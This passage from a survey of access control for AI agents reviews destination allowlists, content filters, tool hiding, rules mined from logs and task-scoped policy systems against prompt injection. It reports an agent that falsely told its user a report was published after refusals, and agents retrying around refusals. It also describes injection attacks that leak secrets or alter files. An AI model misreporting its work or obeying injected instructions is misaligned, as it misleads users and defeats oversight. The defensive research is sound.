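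The mediator restored all the legitimate uploads. It also delivered secrets in two runs of the first set and four runs of the larger set, because the destination was approved and nothing checked the content. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that approving a destination is not the same as approving what the agent sends there.

The pattern reappeared with other software. A further 80 runs combined OpenShell, a sandbox, with SafeAgents, a guard that scans proposed calls and passes some to a language model acting as judge. With the sandbox alone, none of the 12 attacks caused harm, but only two of the four legitimate runs succeeded. With the guard and a mediator, all four legitimate runs succeeded, but at least two of the 12 attacks disclosed a secret. Five of those 12 attack runs had no valid result because the judge failed.

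A few examples in these small tests show that an agent can leak a secret even when its list of allowed destinations is correct. The tests don't establish how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers wrote the tasks themselves and ran each one only twice per configuration.

### Checking what a request contains

The obvious remedy is to inspect the content of permitted requests. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, does this with a proxy that judges each request by its HTTP method, full address and body.

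Singh and Srinivasa tried several content rules. The simplest compared each outgoing message with text from files that contain secrets and blocked any message that matched. It allowed all the legitimate work and stopped both leaks in the first set, but it missed two attacks in the larger set. Both were runs of the same task, so they reflect a single gap. Such a check catches only the forms of a secret that its designer anticipated.

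A broader rule refused all web requests and shell commands once the agent had read a sensitive file, so it did not need to recognise the secret. Six attack runs caused no observed harm, but the rule also refused all ten requests and commands that the agent attempted after reading such a file in legitimate runs. Coding agents often need to read configuration files that contain passwords, so this rule could stop a lot of ordinary work.

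The opposite approach is to define what the agent may send. In another test, the mediator accepted only a few exact messages for one address. It stopped both attacks but also refused both legitimate reports. Their content was correct, but they marked a line break with a backslash and the letter *n*, and the rule required an actual line break. Under a revised rule, the mediator converted such variants to a standard form before comparing them. In four new runs, it delivered both legitimate reports and still stopped both attacks.

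The false blocks came from a formatting detail, not from restricting content. But Singh and Srinivasa revised the rule after seeing the failures, and it covers only one fixed message. An operator could write a similar rule for an automatic status report, but not for bug fixes or emails, because nobody could list every acceptable one.

A language model can judge messages that no fixed format covers, but it may fail. In the runs with SafeAgents, 18 calls reached the judge. It gave no usable verdict on 12, so the system refused them by default. In a replay, the same 12 failed because the judge reached its 256-token limit before finishing its answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it completed all 18 verdicts and would have blocked every call. The test didn't measure how often the judge would block harmless requests, and the mediated requests that leaked secrets never reached the judge.

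Refusals had a side effect here too. After each of the four refusals under the exact-message rule, the agent told the user it had published the report, although it had not tried again and nothing had arrived. A user who relied on the agent's account would not have known about the false block.

*Environment Steering* (2026) advises policy writers against content checks: "Always guard the destination, never the content." It argues that if the user's task names the destination and the agent can send data nowhere else, private data cannot reach an attacker, whatever the message contains. A content scan would therefore add no protection and might block a legitimate message that includes a protected value.

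Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a destination. In *Environment Steering*, a destination can be a particular recipient, account or repository owner, whereas a domain rule permits both the user's and the attacker's accounts on the same code host. Checking the exact recipient would close that gap, but it wouldn't have helped in Singh and Srinivasa's experiment, where the service was the right recipient for the report but should not have received the secret. Similarly, a user may want the agent to post a report to a public status page, but not a password. Checking the recipient is enough only if everyone who can read what arrives is allowed to see anything the agent could send.

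### Removing tools from the model's list

An operator can also fix the list of tools, either by telling the model which ones it may use or by hiding the others. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared the two methods on 507 tools for payments, analytics, customer records and other fields. The tools followed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents discover and call tools. Each agent's role permitted the tools of one field.

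Each of 200 tasks pushed the agent towards a tool outside its role. In one, a user who claimed to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | All tools visible, no instructions | Prompt lists the permitted tools | Proxy hides the other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
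| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The prompt named every permitted tool and prohibited all others, but no model obeyed it every time. The failure rates are weak evidence about today's strongest models, because two of the three models tested are small and all are fairly old. The test also required the models to call a tool, so they could not decline a request. In a second experiment without this requirement, Uppala gave the models 100 requests that no permitted tool could fulfil. With the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call for 99% of them, which suggests that requiring a tool call raised its failure rate in the main test.

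The zeros in the last column follow from the design, as Uppala says. A model that must choose from a list of permitted tools can't choose a forbidden one, so testing 200 tasks proves no more than testing one. The guarantee is useful because it doesn't depend on the model or on how the attacker words the request. The proxy also checks every call when the agent makes it. If the model calls a hidden tool whose name it invented or read in an injected instruction, the call still fails.

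The zero doesn't show that the permitted tools are safe, because an agent could still send a secret through a permitted messaging tool, just as Singh and Srinivasa's agent sent secrets to an approved service. Uppala also excludes attackers who steal the key that certifies an agent's role, attackers who plant malicious tool descriptions in the registry, and agents that pass work to another agent with wider permissions.

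The experiment also doesn't show how often a fixed tool list would obstruct legitimate work. The proxy refused none of the permitted calls the models attempted on 140 legitimate requests, but all these requests stayed within the agent's role. Hiding the other tools, instead of only prohibiting them, raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1%, lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, and hardly changed Haiku's. Requests that span more than one field appear only among the attacks. One asks a customer-records agent to update a client's details and charge the client's card for a renewal. A real employee might be entitled to ask for both, and the list would then block the charge.

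Hiding a tool also doesn't ensure that the model stops when it can't do the job. On the 100 requests that no permitted tool could fulfil, Llama still called a tool 71% of the time with the proxy in place, and Qwen 14%. All these calls were within the agent's permissions, so a count of unauthorised calls would miss any damage from one that changed a record or sent a message.

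## Experiments with rules learned from past tool calls

A rule learned from past tool calls can permit calls that are not in the log, unlike a list compiled from that log. For example, if an agent has read three repositories, all belonging to its own team, an operator could let it read any of that team's repositories, including ones created later. Learned rules might therefore block less new work than a learned list, but they also grant permissions that no earlier run used.

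### Mining rules from an access log

Companies faced this choice with employees long before they had agents. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) rules refer to properties of users and resources, such as a department or a project, instead of naming each one. Writing such rules by hand is difficult and expensive, so *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (Xu and Stoller, 2014) proposed an algorithm that derives them from a log of who used what.

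A log shows the permissions that people used, but not those they had and never needed. Xu and Stoller therefore call it a lower bound, and their algorithm has to be able to grant permissions that don't appear in the log, though it is difficult to decide which ones.

Suppose the billing team runs agents A1 and A2 and owns repositories R1 and R2, while the search team runs agent A3 and owns R3 and R4. The log has five lines:

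| Agent | Agent's team | Operation | Repository | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | billing | read | R1 | billing |
| A1 | billing | read | R2 | billing |
| A2 | billing | read | R1 | billing |
| A3 | search | read | R3 | search |
| A3 | search | read | R4 | search |

Two short rules fit all five lines:

- Any agent may read any repository.
- An agent may read any repository that its own team owns.

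If A1 now asks to read R3, the first rule permits it and the second denies it. It is impossible to tell from the log which rule is right, because A1 may be fixing a bug that involves both teams' code or following an injected instruction.

Xu and Stoller choose between candidate rules with a score, where lower is better:

- score = size of the rules + *w*ₒ × (permissions not in the log / number of users) + *w*ᵤ × (share of log entries that the rules refuse)

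The size is the number of conditions and operations in the rules, if all of them have equal weight. The first rule has only an operation, so its size is 1. It permits 12 combinations of agent and repository, seven of which are not in the log, so its score is 1 + 7*w*ₒ/3. The second rule has an operation and a condition. It permits six combinations, and only one of them (A2 reading R2) is not in the log, so its score is 2 + *w*ₒ/3. The second rule has the lower, and therefore better, score if *w*ₒ is above 0.5, and the first does if it is below. Five separate rules that copy the log would permit nothing new, but their size would be 15.

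The operator sets *w*ₒ, and so decides how permissive the rules will be, before knowing what the next task requires. The last term lets the algorithm drop rare log entries. This gives some protection if the log contains misuse, but an agent's rare entries are often legitimate.

Xu and Stoller report good results on small hand-written policies and on synthetic ones, even when the log contained only a fraction of the permissions. In these tests, the permissions missing from the log followed the same policy as the logged ones, which may not be true when an agent starts a new kind of work.

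Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin (2018) studied how to learn rules from sparse logs. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes overly permissive rules as a central concern when logs are sparse. An agent's log is usually sparse, and there may also be no property in it that explains the agent's choices. Team ownership explains the five lines above, but it is hard to think of a property that the maintainer's blog, the university benchmark and the forum thread from Tuesday's research all have and an attacker's site lacks.

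Language models can also propose rules. In *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, More and Sural (2025) tested Gemini and ChatGPT models on generated data showing which users could access which resources. The models found compact, valid rules for small systems. With more users and resources, their rules became less accurate and much longer than necessary. The task was easier than mining a log, because the data included refusals as well as permissions and the models only had to find the rules behind that same data.

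### Rules that a model drafts and a solver checks

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model to draft rules, but a separate program has to approve each change. ActGov protects agents from prompt injection, and assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that an attacker may control anything a tool returns.

Before a tool call runs, ActGov reduces it to a record with fixed fields, such as whether the task permits this tool, whether the call sends data out, and whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content. Ordinary code fills in some fields, and a language model fills in others by choosing from a short list of values. Ordinary code then applies the rules, so no model makes the final decision. The rules refer to kinds of resource instead of particular names, so they can cover a file or recipient that no earlier run involved.

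ActGov develops the rules in four steps, which it repeats:

1. A language model drafts rules from the specifications of the tools.
2. Traces of harmless tasks, meaning records of their tool calls, reveal rules that are too strict. The model loosens these.
3. Attacks that got through reveal missing rules. The model may use this evidence to tighten the rules but never to add a permission.
4. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for any possible record on which the new rules would violate a fixed safety requirement. If it finds one, the model has to revise the rules.

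For the main experiment, the researchers froze the rules after ten rounds with GPT-5.5 and a human review. The solver covers every possible record, which no number of test runs could do, but it checks only the requirements that somebody wrote down beforehand. It can't check whether a record describes the call correctly or whether the rules permit what the next task needs.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on two benchmarks of agent tasks with injected instructions. In AgentDojo, the agent does office, banking, travel and messaging work. In AgentDyn, the agent often has to take the target of an action from something it reads during the task, so a fixed plan works badly.

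| Benchmark and model | Tasks done, no defence | Tasks done, ActGov | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| AgentDyn, MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 85.7% | 71.4% | 6.9% | 0% |
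| AgentDojo, MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.7% | 73.5% | 3.1% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8% | 75.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 61.2% | 3.6% | 0% |

The columns for tasks done refer to runs without an attack. ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, although few had succeeded without it. It also lowered the share of tasks completed by anywhere from zero to almost 17 percentage points.

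The test tasks came from the same families as the training traces. Zhang and colleagues split each benchmark's pairs of task and attack into two halves, one for developing the rules and one for testing them, so both halves used the same tools. In AgentDyn, the two halves probably shared the tasks themselves. The benchmark has 60 tasks, and a score of 65.0% fits 39 of 60 but couldn't come from a single run of 30 tasks.

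The researchers also applied the rules from each benchmark to the other, using DeepSeek-v4-pro. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it:

| Source of the rules | Tested on AgentDyn | Tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 76.7% | 87.8% |
| AgentDyn | 60.0% | 22.4% |
| AgentDojo | 10.0% | 75.5% |

On AgentDyn, the agent completed 36 of the 60 tasks with rules learned from the same benchmark, but only six with rules learned from AgentDojo. No attack succeeded in either transfer. Zhang and colleagues regard this as intended, since ActGov becomes restrictive when a task is unfamiliar. But a system that refused every call would also have stopped every attack, so the lost tasks are more informative for an operator whose agent moves between kinds of work.

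The false blocks also depended heavily on which model drafted the rules. In a smaller experiment on AgentDyn without human review, the agent completed 53.3% of its tasks under rules drafted by DeepSeek-v4-pro, but only 31.7% and 28.3% under rules from two other models. Attack success was at most 0.7% in all three cases, so an operator who tested only against attacks would not have noticed the difference.

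### Rules that change during use

ActGov's rules stay fixed once the agent is in service. VEPA, the system that Nguyen and colleagues developed at Google, starts with no rules and learns them as it runs. It also reduces each event to a record, with fields for the actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. One rule might block any event in which confidential data goes to a recipient outside the company. If no rule matches, VEPA makes no decision.

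After each round of use, the system receives feedback on whether some of the events should have gone ahead. A language model then proposes changes, such as adding a rule, splitting one that is too broad, or deleting one that causes errors. A conventional program rejects any proposal that contains an invalid rule or a pair of rules that could give opposite results for the same event.

VEPA replays earlier cases against the remaining candidates. Each candidate gets one score for correcting the old rules' mistakes and another for preserving their correct decisions. VEPA selects the candidate whose lower score is highest, so a candidate can't win by correcting the mistakes while undoing the correct decisions.

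A new rule takes effect only after it has agreed with enough feedback. VEPA initially treats every error rate as equally likely and updates its estimate with each case that the rule covers. If a rule has been right *s* times and never wrong, the median estimate of its error rate is 1 − 0.5^(1/(*s*+1)). The rule takes effect when the median falls to 5%, which takes 13 correct cases. With one error it takes about 32 correct cases, and with two errors about 51.

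This threshold is fairly lenient, because a median of 5% leaves an even chance that the true error rate is above 5%. Being 95% confident that the rate is below 5% would take 58 cases without an error. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a rule may also look stronger than it is, because it includes the cases that inspired the rule. Even this threshold is a problem for rare work, because an unusual but legitimate kind of call may not occur 13 times.

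Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on three collections of recorded agent runs, with 3,293 cases in total, and averaged the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse". When they mixed the three collections, VEPA's final score was about 0.86, and the best alternative, a system with safety rules in ordinary language, scored 0.80. VEPA's updates turned 3.8% of previously correct decisions into errors, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for the other adaptive methods. In a separate comparison, removing the program that checks proposals lowered the final score by 0.13.

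The 0.86 applies only to cases that one of VEPA's rules covered. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the three collections separately, the rules covered 80% to 89% of new cases by the end. An operator has to decide how to handle the rest. Refusing them causes false blocks, and allowing them leaves a gap that an attacker could use. The researchers also tried passing the uncovered cases to a language model. This combination also scored better than the alternatives, but an operator can no longer predict the decisions on those cases from the rules.

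These tests provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks. The researchers shuffled the cases, so each new round came from the same collections as the feedback, and they never withheld a whole collection to test transfer. VEPA also has a fixed vocabulary. It can handle a new tool if the existing fields describe everything relevant about it, but it can't express a risk that the fields leave out. Since the runs were recordings, the scores don't measure how many tasks a working agent would have completed under the rules.

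### Templates for the order of calls

Some systems learn which tool calls an agent normally makes and in what order. *AgentGuardian* (2026) generates rules that limit a tool's inputs, the circumstances of a call, and the sequence of calls, and enforces them while the agent runs. A detector can use the same information to raise an alarm instead of blocking the call.

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built such a detector and tested it mainly on two agents with fixed workflows. One directs patients to hospital departments. It gets a list of valid symptom keywords, looks up which departments treat the patient's symptoms, and fetches a checklist from each department. The other submits purchase requests at a car company.

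TraceAegis first uses normal runs to learn which tools are called before which others. It then divides the runs into short sequences of calls, such as those that lead to the orthopaedic department. A language model summarises when each sequence occurs, for example when a patient reports knee or arm pain. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unknown sequence, or if a known sequence occurs under the wrong conditions, such as foot pain leading to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

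The results depended on the language model that TraceAegis used. The published rates imply the following counts, out of 300 abnormal and 300 harmless runs for each agent:

| Model | Clinic: anomalies caught | Clinic: false alarms | Purchasing: anomalies caught | Purchasing: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 289 | 10 | 280 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 291 | 23 | 280 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 290 | about 25 | 279 | 37 |
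| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 282 | 47 | 259 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 280 | 108 | 214 | 65 |

False alarms therefore ranged from 1% to 36% of harmless runs, even though those runs came from the same two workflows as the runs used to build the templates. The benchmark also has no category for unknown sequences that are harmless, the case that matters most for an agent whose tasks vary. Its abnormal runs have either an unknown sequence that is malicious or a known sequence that makes no sense. TraceAegis would by design flag a harmless research task that took the agent through a new series of tools.

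Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. In one attack, text hidden in a repository made the agent write its report before checking its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 manipulated sequences. The researchers give no false-alarm rate for this test, which again used a familiar workflow.

### How much detectors rely on familiar tasks

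*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much a detector benefits from having seen the test tasks before. The main dataset had 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions on 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. The attacks altered a tool's input, its output, or both.

The detectors learned from labelled examples of harmless and attacked sessions, so they did more than flag departures from normal behaviour. Zavrak scored them by AUROC, which is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. One kind of detector could read only the tool names, the length of each response and a numeric code for the arguments, and another could read the text of the arguments and responses:

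| Information available | Training and test share tasks | Test tasks are new |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, lengths and codes | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Without the text, most of the apparent ability to detect attacks disappeared on new tasks. Zavrak explains that different tasks use different tools, so a detector can learn to recognise the tasks in its training data instead of the attacks. The new tasks came from the same five areas of work as the training tasks, so the scores might fall further on tasks outside those areas.

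The best detector on these data, a set of decision trees that used the text, caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of harmless ones on new tasks. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 76 false alarms for each attack it caught. It also works only after a session has ended, so it can't block anything. Some of its accuracy may come from recognising a model's writing style, because one model produced all the attacked sessions, while eight produced the harmless ones.

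On a second collection, with 2,084 tools instead of 34, similar detectors flagged 21% to 31% of harmless sessions and caught only 60% to 65% of the attacks. Zavrak attributes this to shorter sessions and subtler attacks, but the variety of tools may also have contributed. In the first collection, a detector that read the text caught 21 of the 57 attacks that changed only a tool's input. This is worrying for access control because an attacker who wants to redirect an upload may need to change only the address.

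### The source of a 66.7% false-alarm rate

Zavrak also cites an earlier detector with a false-positive rate of 66.7% on harmless data. The source of that figure doesn't support the conclusion that agents behave too variably for anomaly detection to work.

The number comes from Del Rosario (2026), *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*. The detector was a language model with eight billion parameters that Del Rosario had trained further on security material, although Zavrak's comparison lists it as a set of decision trees. Of the 15 harmless traces in the test, the model called ten malicious and five suspicious. With so few traces, the true rate at which it calls harmless traces malicious could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

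The model had no baseline of normal behaviour. Del Rosario estimates that 90% of the model's training data concerned attacks, and concludes that it had learned to treat almost any series of steps as a threat. It had thus rarely seen harmless traces like those in the test. The 66.7% is an example of what can happen when a detector learns mostly from attacks, but it doesn't measure how often an agent departs from its own past behaviour.

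In one false alarm, an agent queried a database, turned the result into a PDF and emailed it, and the model classified this as data exfiltration. Better training data might not prevent such errors because, as with the behavioural twins, the steps alone don't show whether the activity was legitimate. A detector would also need to know whether the user had asked for the report and who was supposed to receive it.

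## Experiments with permissions written for each task

An agent should email a report only if the user asked for one. A system can often determine this from the user's request, but not from a log of earlier tool calls. Several research groups have therefore built systems that create a *task-scoped policy*, a set of permissions that applies to one task and expires when the task ends. A model writes the policy from the request before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

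### From a request to a policy

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) of Google introduced this approach in *Contextual Agent Security*. They argue that a system needs finer rules as it meets more kinds of situations, because a coarse rule will be too strict in some and too loose in others. For example, deleting emails may be fine when the user wants to clear out old messages but not when the user wants a summary of them.

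The Conseca prototype uses a language model separate from the agent to write the policy. This model receives the request, the tools' documentation, and *trusted context*, meaning information the developer considers safe from attackers. In the prototype, this context includes usernames, email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails or files. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's calls against the policy and gives the agent a reason for any refusal.

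In one example, Alice asks her agent to get her unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. The policy includes these rules:

| Tool | Permitted? | Conditions on the arguments | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | yes | the sender is `alice`, the recipient is at `work.com`, and the subject contains "urgent" | the task requires answers to urgent work emails |
| `delete_email` | no | none | the task does not involve deleting emails |

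The destination here is the recipient, which a network filter could not easily check.

The policy is narrower than a list of tools, but it is still imprecise. It permits mail to anyone at the company, and it blocks an urgent answer if the subject line lacks the word "urgent". Its conditions are text patterns, which are easy to get wrong. For example, a pattern that looks for `@work.com` anywhere in an address would accept `eve@work.com.example.net`. A developer can make policies more precise by trusting more context, but an attacker who can influence that context, even by choosing a file name, may be able to influence the policy.

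Tsai and Bagdasarian ran 20 file and email tasks five times each. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that prohibited only deletion, and 12.0 with Conseca. A fixed policy that prohibited all changes stopped every task, since all of them involved writing something. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This evidence is early and comes from one attack and a model that is now old.

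Requests like that exception are the hardest for Conseca, because what the user has authorised depends on the contents of an email. The policy writer is not allowed to read that email, since an attacker might have written it.

### Changing the policy during a run

A follow-up request causes a similar problem. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks a browser agent to comment on a GitLab issue. The policy should let the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. Clearing the agent's context before writing a new policy would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. The researchers leave open how to change the policy safely while the context contains untrusted text.

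Shi, He and colleagues (2025) propose a partial solution in *Progent*. A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. It also specifies whether a refusal ends the run, leaves the decision to the user, or returns an error message to the agent. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent refuses any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and can propose updates as the agent gathers more information. In the main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, who wants a summary of recent emails posted to the user's Slack account. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker.

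| Latest information | Change to the policy | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | permits a search for Alice's email | no |
| Alice's email | adds reading recent emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | yes |
| The user's Slack name, `alice` | limits Slack messages to `alice` | no |
| The injected instruction | would add sending email, if it fools the model | yes |

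The model that proposes updates has to read tool results, so an attacker can try to manipulate it. Progent limits this risk in two ways. A model first decides whether the latest call might justify an update, without seeing the call's result. If so, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy, which a solver compares with the current one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that a policy *P* permits. The new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

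- *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A policy update that permits any call the old policy refused is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only stay the same or shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

### How much depends on the approver

The solver can detect that a policy has become wider, but not whether the task justifies it. Alice's email and the attacker's email can both lead to a request for new permissions, and someone has to tell them apart. Confinement also doesn't make a broad policy safe. If the policy permits Slack messages to anyone, an injected instruction might get the model to limit them to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept that change as a narrowing.

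Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks used for ActGov. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence, 2.5% with only the initial policy, and 1.0% with policy updates, while the agent performed its tasks about as well. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

In these main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore did not limit the permissions, and the good results came from the policies the model wrote. Three kinds of attack aimed at the model that updates the policies raised the attack success rate only slightly. Refusing every expansion stopped more attacks than approving them all. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but the reviewer was playing a security-conscious user.

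Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, and Shi and colleagues conclude that approving them would take little effort. The figure probably depends on the set-up, because they had already permitted common read-only tools in every task. An agent that needed approval for each new website would ask much more often. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such systems by false denials and the burden on users as well as by attacks. The 6% figure is a share of updates, so it doesn't measure how many questions a user would face per task.

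CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), predicts the permissions a task needs before repository text or tool output is available, so text injected there can't influence the prediction. The predicted permissions form a ceiling, and any sub-agents get their permissions from within it. But a fixed ceiling will also block any permission the prediction missed, even if the repository shows that the task needs it.

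### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Conseca checks each call separately, which leaves another gap. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an attacker who controls the agent could get past Conseca with a series of actions that each look harmless but together cause harm.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls agents with rules about sequences of calls. The researchers argue that no fixed policy can bound a general-purpose agent. An agent needs to call `send_money` if the user asks it to refund whoever sent money last week, but the same call would be unauthorized if the user asked only for a summary of the inbox. A fixed policy has to allow the call in both tasks, forbid it in both, or ask the user to confirm every payment. The researchers want to avoid the last option because it shifts the work of enforcement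 onto the user.

A policy that only lists the permitted tools is too loose, even if it was written for the refund, because a hijacked agent could still send any amount to anyone. The correct recipient and amount are in the transaction history, which the policy writer hasn't seen. However, a Sapien policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, and allow a payment only if its recipient and amount match a sender and an amount on that list. An attacker can't change this rule, but may be able to add a transaction to the history.

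Sapien policies can specify the order of calls, allow alternatives and repetition, and let the agent interleave the steps of separate subtasks. If a request depends on a document, a model can write part of the policy after the agent fetches the document. For a request to do the tasks on an online to-do list, the initial policy permits only fetching the list, and the model writes the rest afterward. Outside text then affects the policy, but only text the user has chosen to rely on for deciding what the agent should do. Tiffany and colleagues add that anyone who can edit the list can write a malicious task on it without having to trick the model.

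Code can't check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For these, Sapien can ask a language model a narrow yes-or-no question. The answer can only add a restriction, so fooling that model does not give the agent access to a tool or recipient that the other rules block.

### Sapien's results

Most tests of a defence plant an injection and count how often the attack succeeds, so the result mixes the effect of the policy with the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already controls the agent and can fool every yes-or-no check. They looked for any sequence of calls permitted by the policy that would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write a plain list of permitted tools for each task.

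| Benchmark | Attacks the tool list rules out | Attacks Sapien rules out |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 22.5% to 35.0% | 62.5% to 85.0% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks than AgentDojo and more than 600 tools. The researchers wrote attacks for it that use the same tools as the task, which explains why the tool lists did so badly. Sapien did much better but still left about a third of the attacks on the full benchmark possible. Fewer would succeed in practice, because a real agent would ignore some of the injections.

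The agents completed slightly fewer tasks with the policies than without them. On AgentDojo, they completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with the policies and 45 without. Many of the false blocks came from wrong guesses about data that the policy writer could not see. In one case, a rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the request, but the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury".

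On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, they followed only 17 of 54 refused calls with a permitted one, mostly because the refusal blocked the one action that the task required. Sapien also increased the average time for a Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds, including 148 seconds spent writing the policy.

More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of content, usually text the agent wrote. One attacker aimed to change a rejection to a "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. The agent needs permission to write that file, so a rule about tools and destinations can't prevent the change.

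### When a model writes the rules for a model

Tiffany and colleagues argue that writing a policy and acting as the agent carry different risks, so using one language model to restrict another isn't circular, even though each Sapien test used the same model for both jobs. The policy writer reads only the request and the tool documentation, so an injection in an email or web page can't reach it, except through a document to which the user has delegated part of the task. Its job is also short and well defined, whereas an agent takes many steps during which it can drift from the goal or improvise.

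This approach works well against prompt injection if the tool documentation is trustworthy, but it is weaker against ordinary mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that Conseca's guarantees depend on the policy writer being safe. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models both omitted permissions the work required and granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling such a model to be stricter would not correct both errors. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request such as "handle my inbox" would produce a broad policy.

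The results suggest that the policy writer's mistakes caused a fairly small part of the security problem in these tests. Unnecessarily loose rules accounted for 1.8% of the attacks that remained possible on AgentDojo and 16% of those on Toolathlon.

### Enforcement in the operating system

Checks on tool calls are weakest for tools that run arbitrary code, so Tiffany and colleagues disabled a general-purpose Python tool in their Toolathlon tests, even though coding agents depend on such tools.

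ActPlane (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) enforces its rules in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so it can observe files, processes and network connections even when a script causes the activity. One rule stops the agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last change. ActPlane also labels processes by what they have read, so a rule can block internet connections from a process that has read a password file. A privileged process loads the main rules before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions but can't weaken those rules.

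Zheng and colleagues also tested whether explaining refusals helps. ActPlane detected about three quarters of 114 rule violations in coding work, with or without explanations. Agents corrected their behaviour in 86 cases with an explanation and in 27 without one. But ActPlane also wrongly disrupted 18 of 76 compliant cases with explanations, compared with one without. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18, and the agents may have obeyed mistaken refusals more readily when given a reason.

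A wider test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that could be completed only by doing something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or wiping system settings. A model read only the task description and wrote rules against harmful actions. Unsafe outcomes occurred in 106 tasks without ActPlane and 28 with it. Those 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside another service that ActPlane did not observe.

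ActPlane also triggered on 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it, when a rule matched a harmless action close to a prohibited one. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many of these tasks then failed, so the figure is only a rough guide to false blocks. For 58 tasks, the model produced no usable policy because the description named no concrete action that the operating system could observe.

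These results apply only partly to task-scoped permissions. The rules prohibited particular actions and allowed everything else, so an agent with no usable policy had no additional limits. The harm was also part of the assigned task, where the policy writer could look for it, whereas an injected instruction normally appears only after the agent has started work.

### A research task with no list of sites

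None of these experiments focused on open-ended web research, which is the hardest case. Suppose again that a user asks which PDF-parsing library a project should adopt. The policy writer can permit searches and forbid the agent from sending email or changing the repository. It may also guess some useful sites, such as the documentation of well-known libraries. But it can't name the maintainer's blog or the forum thread in advance, so its rule for fetching pages will either omit sites the task needs or permit every site.

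Sapien's language makes a compromise possible. A policy for this task could be:

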